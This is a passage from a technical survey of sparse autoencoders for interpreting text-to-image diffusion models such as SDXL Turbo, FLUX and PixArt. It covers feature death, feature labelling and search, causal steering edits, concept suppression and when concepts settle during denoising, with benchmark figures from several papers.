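A model that takes 50 steps produces 50 different sets of activations at every layer. The simplest approach is to train a separate SAE for each step. Each SAE fits its step well, but feature 17 at step 10 is unrelated to feature 17 at step 11, so following a concept through generation requires matching features across steps afterwards. A single SAE for all steps avoids the matching, but it has to fit activations whose mean and spread change as the noise disappears.

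Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, keep one dictionary for all steps and tell the SAE which step it is processing. Before encoding, they adjust the activation:

x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift

The scale and shift depend on the denoising step, and their starting values come from the diffusion model's own normalisation layers. Huang and colleagues trained an SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, on 80,000 images with captions. They compared TIDE with a plain SAE, and also trained both on a random sixteenth of the image positions. These are the averages on images from outside the training set:

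| Method | Squared error | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SAE | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain SAE, one sixteenth of positions | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, one sixteenth of positions | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Information about the step reduced the squared error by 17–19% but had less effect on the cosine similarity than sampling positions did. The reconstructions are close partly because the SAEs are not very sparse. Huang and colleagues used 73,728 features and a sparsity of 5%. If this means that 5% of the features are active at once, each activation is reconstructed from about 3,700 features, compared with 10 or 20 in most of the SDXL Turbo experiments.

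*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses one dictionary for all 50 steps and for the same four blocks of SDXL. A small adapter for each block and a correction for each step make the activations more alike before encoding. The shared SAE explained 60.0% of the variance with 28.1 million parameters, while four separate SAEs explained 50.8% with 104.9 million. The comparison is uneven because Lei and Yao ran the separate SAEs on one-step generation. The shared dictionary was also less consistent across random seeds. Its selections of the ten features most relevant to a concept had an overlap of 0.525 (where 1 is identical), compared with 0.737 for the separate dictionaries.

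An SAE can also be trained on a position's concatenated activations from all steps. But Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) warn in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* that such an SAE wastes features on content carried over from earlier steps.

### Sparse autoencoders on FLUX

U-Nets are convenient for training SAEs because they have a small number of distinct blocks, and the most influential ones work on a small grid. FLUX.1 has many similar layers, and for a 1024×1024 image, each has 4,096 positions with 3,072 numbers per position. Surkov and colleagues trained one SAE on the updates of layer 18 in FLUX.1-schnell, using a tenth of the positions from each of a million images. They chose this layer because changing it had a large effect on the image. The SAE's features also worked in the 25-step FLUX.1-dev, but high-quality results required adding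 a feature's vector to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. The only evidence for this is example images.

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) studied FLUX.1-schnell in more detail, mostly using full activations from layer 18 during one-step generation of 256×256-pixel images. In the first SAEs, more than 99% of features were dead, and the auxiliary loss didn't help. A few dozen directions contained most of the variance, so the live features were concentrated in those directions. After the activations were whitened, fewer than 30% of features were dead. Whitening means subtracting the mean, rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation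 without the rotation worked about as well.

Shabalin and colleagues also tested two simpler dictionaries. One used the individual neurons of the model's feed-forward layers. The other came from inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), which goes through the training data and adds to the dictionary any activation that the current dictionary reconstructs poorly. This takes minutes, but ITDA has no trained encoder, so a search procedure has to find the weights for each new activation.

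ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than SAEs with similar dictionary sizes. To compare interpretability, Shabalin and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash describe what each feature's strongest images had in common and then judge whether other images fitted the description. SAEs and ITDA scored about equally well, and neurons scored worse, although a few had extremely high scores. But when the researchers looked at the features themselves, SAE features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces, while ITDA features stood for colours, textures and regions. The automatic scoring treated both kinds of feature alike, so its results don't show which dictionary is better for finding objects.

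Steering with the SAE features had limits. An anime feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five of seven steps, because steering all seven caused visible artefacts. Subtracting features could remove only small details.

### Why features die

The results on FLUX fit an explanation that Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, developed from experiments on language, vision, protein and genomic models. With the bias at zero, as it is when training starts, a feature with encoder row w has the score

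w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. The first part is the same for every input. If the mean is large, features that point away from it have negative scores on every input and never activate, while those that point towards it win a place in the top k every time. The result depends mainly on

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate. For 100,000 inputs, the share of features whose scores are always negative at the start is about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If γ = 5, this is 20%. Including the features that have positive scores but never reach the top k, the share is about Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t is the value for which Φ(t) = 1 − k/n and n is the dictionary size. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, this comes to 94%.

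Some of these features revive during training. The auxiliary loss speeds this up for features that other features keep out of the top k, but not for those with permanently negative scores, which revive only once the bias b has moved close to the mean. If γ is high, this takes too long to be practical. Subtracting the mean before training reduced the share of features dead at the start from 83% to almost zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold 3. Some layers still had dead features because their variance was concentrated in a few directions, and whitening revived those features. Simon and colleagues recommend calculating γ before training, which requires only a sample of activations.

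### Position, splitting and random seeds

A live feature may still be hard to use if its activation depends on position in the image. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues found features in mid.0 that responded to the left part of faces or to the border of the image. Linear probes predicted an image position's coordinates from the inputs of all four blocks with 95–99% accuracy, even though the model has no explicit position encoding for the image grid. A feature for "left side of the image" is a legitimate layout concept, but a "dog" feature that responds only to dogs on the left would mislead readers about where the model represents dogs. Averaging a feature's activation map over many different images shows whether it activates mainly in one part of the image.

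One concept may also be split over several features. For a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, the party was spread over several features of down.2.1, including ones for people in the background, decorations and celebration backgrounds. Two more features affected the tuxedo, one changing the type of suit and the other the shirt. Switching off one party feature leaves the rest of the party in place. How finely concepts split depends partly on the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses. Lei and Yao describe SAEmnesia, a method that uses labelled concepts during training to gather each concept into fewer features.

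Training the same SAE from a different random seed gives a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than SAEs that use a penalty to keep activations sparse.

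Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found better agreement in a smaller language model, GPT-2, with 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run's dictionary had a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either almost always or almost never, and the stable ones accounted for most of the reconstruction. The unstable ones together covered much the same subspace in every run, so they were not random, but each SAE divided that subspace into features differently.

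No comparable count is available for diffusion models, but a researcher who wants to base a claim on one feature can easily run the same check by training a few more SAEs and seeing whether the feature reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs and built new SAEs from the most stable ones, with almost no loss of explained variance. Archetypal SAEs, which tie their features to typical data points, are a disputed remedy. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their reported stability to the use of the same starting values in every run.

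### Good reconstruction with few usable features

The early SAEs on FLUX explained more than 60% of the variance with fewer than 1,000 live features. In *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of 150 SAEs on diffusion transformers explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features. When a few directions contain nearly all the variance, a few features can reproduce it, and the concepts a researcher is looking for may be in the little variance that remains.

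A dictionary with many live features may still not contain the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) made artificial activations from known features so they could check which ones SAEs recovered. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, they compared fully trained SAEs with versions that restricted either the feature vectors or the activation patterns to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs. An SAE with random feature vectors and the same k and dictionary size is therefore a harder baseline to beat than individual neurons.

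## Naming sparse features and testing their effects

A trained SAE has thousands of features, identified only by numbers. To make a dress red in SDXL Turbo, a user would have to choose from 5,120 features in each block. Researchers can name features by studying the images that activate them, or start from a concept and search for features that match it. A name found either way only describes when the feature is active. To find out whether the feature also puts the concept into an image, researchers have to change the feature during generation.

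### Describing the strongest images

One way to name a feature is to show a vision-language model the images that activate it most and ask what they have in common. To label features in the block down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4o images unrelated to each feature, images with gradually increasing activation, and those that activated it most. They also included copies with the inactive regions hidden. GPT-4o's labels included "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and the much vaguer "Concept of containment or organized enclosure".

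The mean CLIP similarity between a label and its feature's top images was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for an image generated from the label. Surkov and colleagues also generated images from the 100 captions most similar to each label. On average, the feature was active in at least one part of 60% of these images, compared with 6% for the random baseline. It may have been inactive in the other 40% because the label is too broad or because the feature misses some examples of its concept. GPT-4o's labels for the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects, were unsatisfactory.

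### Matching features to object masks

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, object to labelling with language models. They point out that these models make mistakes about counts and positions, sometimes mention objects that aren't there, and are too expensive to run on more than a few dozen images per feature. Their own pipeline, for Stable Diffusion 1.4, uses only vision networks:

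1. Generate images from a set of prompts and record where each feature is active.
2. Run an image tagger, an object detector and a segmentation network on the finished images to get a label and a mask for every object.
3. Compare each feature's active region with the masks, and give the feature an object's label if the two overlap enough.

Each feature ends up with a list of objects, summarized by the average of their Word2Vec embeddings, which are vectors that represent word meanings.

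The overlap rule determines which concepts this method can name. Suppose the rule requires an IoU above 0.5, and a dog's mask covers 40 positions. A feature that is active at 30 positions, 24 of them on the dog, has an IoU of 24/46 = 0.52 and gets the label "dog". A feature for dogs' ears that is active at four positions, all on the dog, has an IoU of 0.10, so it gets no label, even if it responds to every dog. Styles and lighting have no outline, so the method can't name them.

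### Searching with a text query

*D-Scope* avoids written labels. Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 images, and for each feature they kept the 64 with the strongest activation. From each image they cut out a patch around the position where the feature was strongest. SigLIP 2, a pair of image and text networks similar to CLIP, turned each patch into a vector e_j of length 1. The feature's position in the search index is their average, weighted by the activation strengths a_j and rescaled to length 1:

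v = normalise(a_1·e_1 + … + a_64·e_64)

A search converts the user's text into a SigLIP 2 vector and returns the feature whose v is most similar to it. The index excludes features active in fewer than 64 of the images. Across 30 dictionaries of 18,432 features each, the index held between 373 and 18,298 features.

A search for "red dress" may return a feature for dresses, which doesn't help change the colour. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a contrastive search, which subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress". For example, in a toy space with one coordinate for dresses and one for redness, "red dress" could be (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" (1, 0). In the direct search, a dress feature at (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a redness feature at (0, 1) scores 0.6. The difference between the two queries, rescaled to length 1, is (−0.32, 0.95), so in the contrastive search the redness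 feature scores 0.95 and the dress feature scores −0.32.

If a feature responds to two unrelated things, the average may lie between them and resemble neither. Users can check for this by looking at the patches.

### From a concept to a set of features

A single feature may not be enough to cover a concept. SAeUron, a method that Cywiński and Deja introduced in 2025 for removing concepts from diffusion models, ranks all the features in a dictionary by

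score_i = μ_i(concept) / Σ_j μ_j(concept) − μ_i(other) / Σ_j μ_j(other)

where μ_i is the mean activation of feature i on images with the concept or on other images. If a feature accounts for 8% of all activation on images of dogs and 1% elsewhere, its score is 0.07. A grass feature with 12% and 11% scores only 0.01, despite being more active on images of dogs. SAeUron then generates images with many combinations of strength and number of features, and keeps the combination that removes the concept best.

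Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, replaces most of this search with probes:

1. Generate images of the concept and of other concepts, and use the segmentation network SAM 3 to outline the objects.
2. Compute SAeUron's score using only the positions inside the outlines, so that shared backgrounds don't count.
3. Train a linear probe to tell positions inside the concept's outline from those outside it, and choose the smallest number of top features that gives at least 95% of the accuracy reached with all features.
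4. Train another probe on the raw activations, and choose the weakest edit that changes its answer at 95% of positions.

Selecting features this way takes about 28 trillion arithmetic operations per concept, roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron's search, but SAeUron's figure includes finding a good strength. ESSI gets much better removal results when it also tests strengths by generating images. That takes another 31 quadrillion operations, which makes its total about eight times lower than SAeUron's.

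### Choosing the concepts in advance

Supervised methods start with a list of concepts and train features to match them. CASL (concept-aligned sparse latents) learns a mapping on top of a trained SAE. According to Baker, training it requires passes through both the U-Net and CLIP, for a total of about 56 quadrillion operations per concept.

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) chose the features in advance instead of discovering them without supervision. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a fixed list of attributes, such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "gun", and gave each attribute ten numbers of its own. These numbers are zero for prompts without the attribute and take the same learned values for every prompt with it. A linear decoder learns to reconstruct Stable Diffusion 3.5's prompt embeddings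 from these numbers. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

To change a character's hair, the researchers replaced the ten numbers for brown hair with those for blond hair. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair changed correctly in all of them, including images with combinations of attributes absent from the training prompts. Other parts of the image sometimes changed too. A method like this can control concepts that someone has listed, but it can't discover others. An attribute's name may also leave out some of what its numbers encode, depending on the prompts. If guns always came with hats in the training set, the numbers for "gun" could encode hats as well.

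### Synthesising an image for a feature

A feature's strongest images depend on what is in the collection, and they may share several properties. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, instead compute an image that activates the feature as strongly as possible. In their method, latent visualization by optimization, gradient ascent looks for a latent z that maximises

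f_i(√ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, t) − R(z)

where f_i is the activation of feature i at noise level t, and R penalises latents that the decoder would turn into oversaturated images. They choose up to three noise levels at which the feature is often among the 20 most active. Decoding the result gives a picture to look at. Each feature takes about a minute on one A100 graphics card.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski used SAeUron's SAE for one layer of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images that activated feature 9984 most strongly had no object or texture in common, but the images synthesised for the feature consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right. When the researchers looked at the original images again, they saw the same diagonal layout. Feature 10331 produced human figures at two of three noise levels. Single channels of the layer, without an SAE, produced mixtures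 such as eyes, paws and feathers.

The synthesised images are suggestive, but they were made under unusual conditions. One image for feature 9984 reached an activation of 10.6, while ordinary generation produced at most 3 to 4, so it may show a response that never occurs in practice. Optimising from random noise only produced more noise, so each run started from an image made by steering with the same feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also ran the method with and without the added noise ε, kept the better image for each feature, and judged the results by eye. A good follow-up would compare feature 9984's activation on new images with and without a diagonal layout.

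### Adding a feature inside a mask

The basic causal test generates an image twice from the same prompt and starting noise, and in the second run adds the feature's vector d_i to the activations in a chosen region:

h′_p = h_p + s · M_p · d_i

M_p is 1 at positions inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and s is the strength. If the name is right, the concept should appear inside the region and everything else should stay the same. The mask only controls where the vector enters the network. Later attention layers can carry its effect anywhere in the image, so the test has to measure changes both inside and outside the region.

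The strength of an edit needs a meaningful unit. Surkov and colleagues used a fixed number for each edit. Tinaz and colleagues found that one number didn't suit all objects, so they scaled the strength by the size of the SAE's activations at each position. Xu and colleagues set s = ρ · R(t), where R(t) is the typical length of an activation at denoising step t, so ρ = 0.1 sets the strength to a tenth of that length at every step.

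As the previous section explained, edits to models with classifier-free guidance work best with opposite signs in the two passes. If w = 4 and the edit shifts whichever prediction it enters by about δ, the options compare as follows:

| Edit to the pass with the prompt | Edit to the pass without it | Shift in the guided prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +δ | +δ | 5δ − 4δ = δ |
| +2δ | +2δ | 10δ − 8δ = 2δ |
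| +δ | none | 5δ |
| +δ | −δ | 5δ + 4δ = 9δ |

Even at double strength, editing both passes has less effect than editing only the pass with the prompt. This fits the tiger-texture experiment on SDXL, in which the edit to one pass produced visible texture and the doubled edit to both passes did not.

Edits are more local in some blocks than in others. Surkov and colleagues strengthened features in SDXL Turbo where they were already active, and measured the average change in pixel colour on a scale from 0 to 765. For up.0.1, which mainly affects colour and texture, the change was 98.9 inside the active area and 34.7 outside. For down.2.1, which affects composition, the figures were 128.9 and 105.6. (The caption of their table gives the two numbers in the opposite order, which contradicts the text and is probably a mistake.) A composition feature has to affect the whole image, so a large change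 outside the active area does not always mean the feature is bad.

### Transferring features between images

Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with simpler alternatives on their own benchmark, RIEBench. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. The model generates both images from the same noise, and a segmentation network outlines the two animals. The researchers then generate the bunny image again, adding the features most characteristic of the pig and subtracting those most characteristic of the bunny. A good edit raises the image's CLIP similarity to the pig prompt while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original image low.

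The nine edit categories are changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. Surkov and colleagues prepared 50 pairs for each category and kept the 296 of 450 in which both images showed the right things and the outlines were correct. Results could be worse on pairs where the model or the outlines fail.

They compared the SAE features with the model's individual neurons and with activation steering, which transfers the whole block update instead of selected features. At the same LPIPS distance, SAE features gave higher CLIP similarity in every category except deleting an object. Steering was also highly effective, and the SAE results approached it as they transferred more features. This is expected, because enough features together reproduce the original update, apart from the reconstruction error. The main advantage of SAE features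 is that users can transfer part of a difference and inspect what each feature represents.

Most of the features selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most of those for the other categories came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, despite its strong effect on composition, perhaps because both prompts in a pair usually produce similar compositions.

### D-Scope's thousand edits

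RIEBench needs to generate the target image before choosing features. Xu and colleagues tested whether a text search can find a useful feature without generating that image. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, using five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. They used the 30 SAEs from the middle layer to edit images. They also tried SANA-Sprint's SAEs on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled.

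The benchmark has 100 target concepts with ten prompts each. Half the prompts don't specify the attribute, and the other half specify a competing one, such as a green dress that should become red. SAM 3 outlines the object, and the edit adds the vector of a single retrieved feature inside the outline at every step. The target gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and a crop around the object. LPIPS, computed outside the outline, measures damage to the rest of the image.

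An oracle baseline generates the target image from a prompt that describes the finished edit. Its direction is the difference between the original and target images' average activations on the object. The table compares this baseline with the best dictionary for each model, using contrastive search. Gains are in thousandths of a point of cosine similarity.

| Model | Oracle's gain | Best feature's gain | Share of oracle's gain | Oracle's damage | Feature's damage |
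| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 86% | 0.147 | 0.166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 78% | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 | 86% | 0.219 | 0.242 |

The 86% is a share of the average gain, not the share of edits that succeeded. The oracle isn't an upper limit on the gain, because rewriting the prompt on Nitro-1-PixArt gained more (36.4), though it did nearly five times as much damage. Averaged over all 15 dictionaries for each model, the features achieved 79%, 69% and 82% of the oracle's gain. Colours and textures were easier to change than states and shapes, such as opening a closed umbrella.

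Contrastive search gave a higher average gain than direct search for every dictionary on every model. The improvement was at least 40% on the two SANA models but only 11% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Contrastive search didn't consistently reduce the damage, which rose for all 15 dictionaries on SANA.

These results are optimistic because Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths from 0.05 to 1.5 for every image and reported the one with the highest target gain. A user who has to fix the strength in advance would do worse. This procedure also makes useless directions look effective. If a direction raised or lowered the score at random and independently at each strength, at least one of the ten results would be positive 99.9% of the time. The benchmark has no random features for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from trying ten strengths. Xu and colleagues also use SigLIP 2 to retrieve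 the feature, pick the strength and score the result, so its errors on a concept could go unnoticed at all three stages.

Looking only at the target gain can also hide damage to the rest of the image. In one "red dress" example, ρ = 0.15 adds a vector with 15% of the typical activation length at every position on the dress. Raising ρ to 0.30 doubles the vector's length and nearly doubles the damage outside the dress, without increasing the target gain. The benchmark uses damage only to break ties, so it would select 0.15 here, but it would have selected 0.30 if the gain had been even slightly higher at that strength. Reporting the gain at a fixed level of damage would avoid this problem.

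### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature can respond reliably to a concept without being able to produce it. The encoder determines when the feature is active, the decoder provides the vector that an edit adds, and later layers determine how this vector affects the image. Naming methods that rely on a feature's activations mostly test the encoder.

SDXL Turbo's mid.0 block has several features of this kind. Their heat maps and the images that activate them most strongly fit meanings such as "left part of faces" or "neck accessories", but most edits with them had very subtle effects. In up.0.0, Surkov and colleagues changed features for party decorations, tent tops and suit buttons with the expected results, but changing a feature for pavilions didn't have the effect its images suggested. Similarly, steering with Szokalski and Modrzejewski's diagonal feature produced a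 fairly uniform grey-beige pattern with no consistent diagonal.

Xu and colleagues used 77 labelled images to find the SANA-Sprint feature that best separated nude from non-nude images. The feature had an AUC of 0.980 on 118 new images, which included difficult cases such as swimwear and bare limbs. A safety filter could use this feature even if changing it had no effect on the image.

To see what each feature produces, Surkov and colleagues gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt, turned off all the other features in down.2.1, and turned on that feature at k times its average strength when active. They multiplied by k, the number of features the SAE normally keeps, to make up for the features that were off. The CLIP similarity between the resulting images and GPT-4o's labels averaged 0.19, close to the 0.21 for the images that activate the features most strongly, so features in this block that detect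 a concept can often produce it too. Xu and colleagues cite work on language models in which choosing features by their effects on the output improved steering.

### Suppressing a concept

Studies suppress features in different ways. Setting a feature to zero removes only its current activation. To keep an object out of part of an image, Tinaz and colleagues subtract the vectors of the object's features at every position in that part, even where the features are inactive. SAeUron multiplies a feature's activation by a negative number that depends on the feature's mean activation. If the mean is 2 and the current activation is 3, a multiplier of −1 × 2 changes the activation to −6. This subtracts nine times the feature's vector, although only three times the vector was present. Subtracting more than was present can destroy a concept that the model normally represents elsewhere, so the edit's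 success doesn't prove that the model relied on this feature.

Baker compared SAeUron, ESSI and CASL on SDXL Turbo by using each to remove 20 kinds of object from images in 50 styles. "Removed" is the share of images of the target object in which a classifier no longer recognised it, and "kept" is the classifier's accuracy on the other objects. The automatic strengths came from a probe, without generating images, while the searched strengths came from trying several on generated images.

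| Method | Removed, automatic (%) | Kept, automatic (%) | Removed, searched (%) | Kept, searched (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAeUron | 72.2 | 97.8 | 93.7 | 98.3 |
| ESSI | 67.6 | 99.0 | 82.7 | 99.5 |
| CASL, down.2.1 | 28.5 | 72.2 | 19.1 | 81.2 |

SAeUron removed objects best with either kind of strength. CASL's average of the two scores was about 50%, roughly what a method would get by leaving every image unchanged. This may be an unfair test of CASL, which was designed for facial attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 denoising steps.

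Baker also tested the same features by adding them to images of other objects. The score divides the average change in the classifier's output for the added object by the average change for the other 19 objects, ignoring the direction of each change. ESSI's best score was 2.64, SAeUron's was 2.59 and CASL's was 0.64. A high score means the edit mainly affected the intended class, but it doesn't guarantee that the object appeared.

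The automatic strengths show that checking the activations can be misleading. ESSI looks for an edit that stops a probe from detecting the object in at least 95% of the positions where it did before. Yet the classifier still recognised the object in about a third of the finished images. Baker notes that later blocks and the prompt can restore a concept removed from one block.

Xu and colleagues applied a version of SAeUron's method to ten styles, editing one feature per style. They got the following results with the best dictionaries among those that left other styles and objects at least 90% recognisable on average. The classifier no longer recognised the target style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint images and 44.0% of Nitro-1-PixArt images. When they edited another style's feature instead, the rates were 3.5% and 1.2%, about the same as with no edit. Results varied widely by style and model. On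 SANA-Sprint, the edit removed the mosaic style from all images and the neon lines style from only 2.5%, while on Nitro-1-PixArt it removed mosaic from 32.5% and neon lines from 90%.

Editing the wrong feature as a control matters because an edit that damages the image can appear to suppress the target style. With one SANA-Sprint dictionary, editing the style's feature suppressed the style in 89.0% of images, but editing the wrong feature also suppressed it in 49.5%. Accuracy on the other styles fell to 52.6%.

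Even with a good control, a classifier's output is not enough to establish that a concept is gone. In some of Xu and colleagues' images, the classifier labeled the image as a different style although brushwork or mosaic structure was still visible. A common failure when deleting objects in RIEBench was that the object moved to another part of the image, so a test limited to the original outline would have counted the deletion as a success.

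## Finding when a concept is settled during generation

Many of the feature edits described so far acted at every denoising step, so they don't show when the model settles a concept. A concept is readable at a step if someone can predict it from the activations, changeable if an intervention at that step still alters it in the finished image, and fixed if the intervention no longer does. A dog's position, for example, can be both readable and changeable at the same step. Whether it is fixed depends on the intervention, since a new prompt may fail to move the dog at a step where a large change to the activations still moves it.

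### Separate dictionaries for three stages

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs on activations from the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they label t = 1, 0.5 and 0. They then used the features' object labels to predict where the objects in a prompt would end up:

1. At each image position, find the most active features and convert their labels into a word vector.
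2. Compare that vector with the one for an object in the prompt, such as "church".
3. Mark the positions where the similarity exceeds a threshold.

On 5,000 new prompts, masks predicted from the middle block at the first step had a mean IoU of about 0.26 with the objects in the finished images, even though the running estimate of the clean picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. Accuracy levelled off by the middle step. An IoU of 0.26 is modest, since a mask covering the whole image scored about 0.2 in Tang and colleagues' test on other images, but the middle block has a grid of only 8×8 positions, which limits how well any mask can fit.

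Steering provides stronger evidence. To control layout, the researchers added an object's features inside one quadrant of the image and subtracted them everywhere else. They tested ten objects in each of the four quadrants and used CLIPSeg to find each object's centre. To control style, they added a single feature at every position, using features for a cartoon look, paintings, and sea and sand. They counted a style edit as a success if it increased the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's label by any amount.

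| Stage | Range of t | Object in the chosen quadrant | Style edit succeeded | LPIPS of the style edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 1.0 to 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.385 |
| Final | 0.2 to 0 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.114 |

The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style. Chance is 0.25 for the quadrants, so layout could be changed early but was almost fixed by the middle stage. In one middle-stage example, pushing "book" into the top left turned a teacup there into a book but left the large book in place. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, and final-stage edits changed only minor textures.

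The layout comparison is not entirely fair, because the edits had a nominal strength of 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the final one. Some of the drop from 0.80 to 0.35 may come from the weaker edit, although the middle-stage edits were already strong enough to distort the images. The success rates for style also overstate the edits' effect, since an edit that changed the CLIP score at random would succeed half the time. The average gain in CLIP similarity was 0.021 in the middle stage and at most 0.007 in the other two.

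### Switching the prompt partway through

Changing the prompt during generation tests the same question without any access to activations. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, turned this into a measurement:

1. Write a base prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and a concept prompt, such as "a realistic photo of an old person".
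2. Discard random seeds for which the base prompt already produces the concept. If too few seeds remain, also steer the base run away from the concept with a negative prompt.
3. Start generating with the base prompt, switch to the concept prompt at time τ, and finish the image.
4. Ask a vision-language model whether the image shows the concept.
5. Repeat for every switching time and for 100 seeds.

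Here τ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0. The success curve C(τ) is the share of seeds for which the concept appears after a switch at τ. Its crossing times are

τ_q = the smallest τ for which C(τ) ≥ q

with q = 0.5 and q = 0.7. A large τ_50 means that the concept has to enter the prompt early. The difference τ_70 − τ_50 measures how sharply the chance of success falls.

For example, suppose 20 seeds give these results for "old":

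| Switch at τ | Images showing an old person | C(τ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 13 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 |

The smallest τ with at least 50% success is τ_50 = 0.6, and the smallest with at least 70% is τ_70 = 0.7, a difference of 0.1. Changing the prompt after 20 of 50 steps still has a better than even chance of making the person old. Twenty seeds are too few to be sure of these results, because the 95% confidence interval for 13 successes out of 20 is 0.43 to 0.82, which includes both the 50% and 70% thresholds. For 65 out of 100, the interval is 0.55 to 0.74.

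Sammani and colleagues measured these curves for about 800 concept descriptions on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1-dev. Style, time of day, weather, season and colour had to be added earliest. Age and gender could be added as late as around the middle of generation, and accessories even later. For accessories, τ_50 was 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 0.41 in SDXL and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The results don't seem to depend much on the choice of judge or the prompt wording. Four vision-language models used as judges gave similar curves for animals in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and paraphrasing the base prompts preserved the overall pattern.

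How late a concept can be added to the prompt also depends on the setting. In SDXL, a baby could be added later to a playground scene than to a bus stop scene, and medical scrubs later to a hospital scene than to a street scene. A concept that is unusual for its setting has to be in the prompt earlier, so a single time for "clothing" or "age" hides a lot of variation.

Concepts generally had to enter earlier in the two rectified-flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and the curves were steeper. The time scale may explain part of this difference. The noise level at τ = 0.5 on Ho and colleagues' schedule corresponds to τ = 0.77 in a plain rectified flow, so a concept settled at the same noise level in both would seem to settle much earlier in the flow model. The tested models use other schedules, so the real shift may be smaller or larger.

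Switching the other way, from the concept prompt to the base prompt, tests whether a concept can still be removed. Removal generally stopped working much earlier than insertion. At some steps, therefore, switching prompts can still add glasses to a face but can no longer remove them if the original prompt included them.

The curves are also useful for editing. On 88 prompt pairs with 20 seeds each, switching prompts at the 50% crossing preserved the original image better than null-text inversion combined with Prompt-to-Prompt (CLIP similarity 0.889 against 0.867). It also changed the image more consistently in the direction implied by the prompt change (0.139 against 0.098). Switching earlier strengthened the edit but preserved less of the original.

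### Sparse features for what changes between steps

Prompt switching treats the model as a black box, so it can't identify which internal features carry a change. Separate SAEs for each step can't follow a feature through generation. Yeung and colleagues instead train one SAE on a position's activations from several steps, after removing what each step inherits from the one before.

They recorded the middle block's update in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of 50 denoising steps. For each image position, a linear regression predicts the normalised activation a_i at one recorded step from the activation at the previous one. The residual is the part that the regression misses:

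r_i = a_i − (W_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

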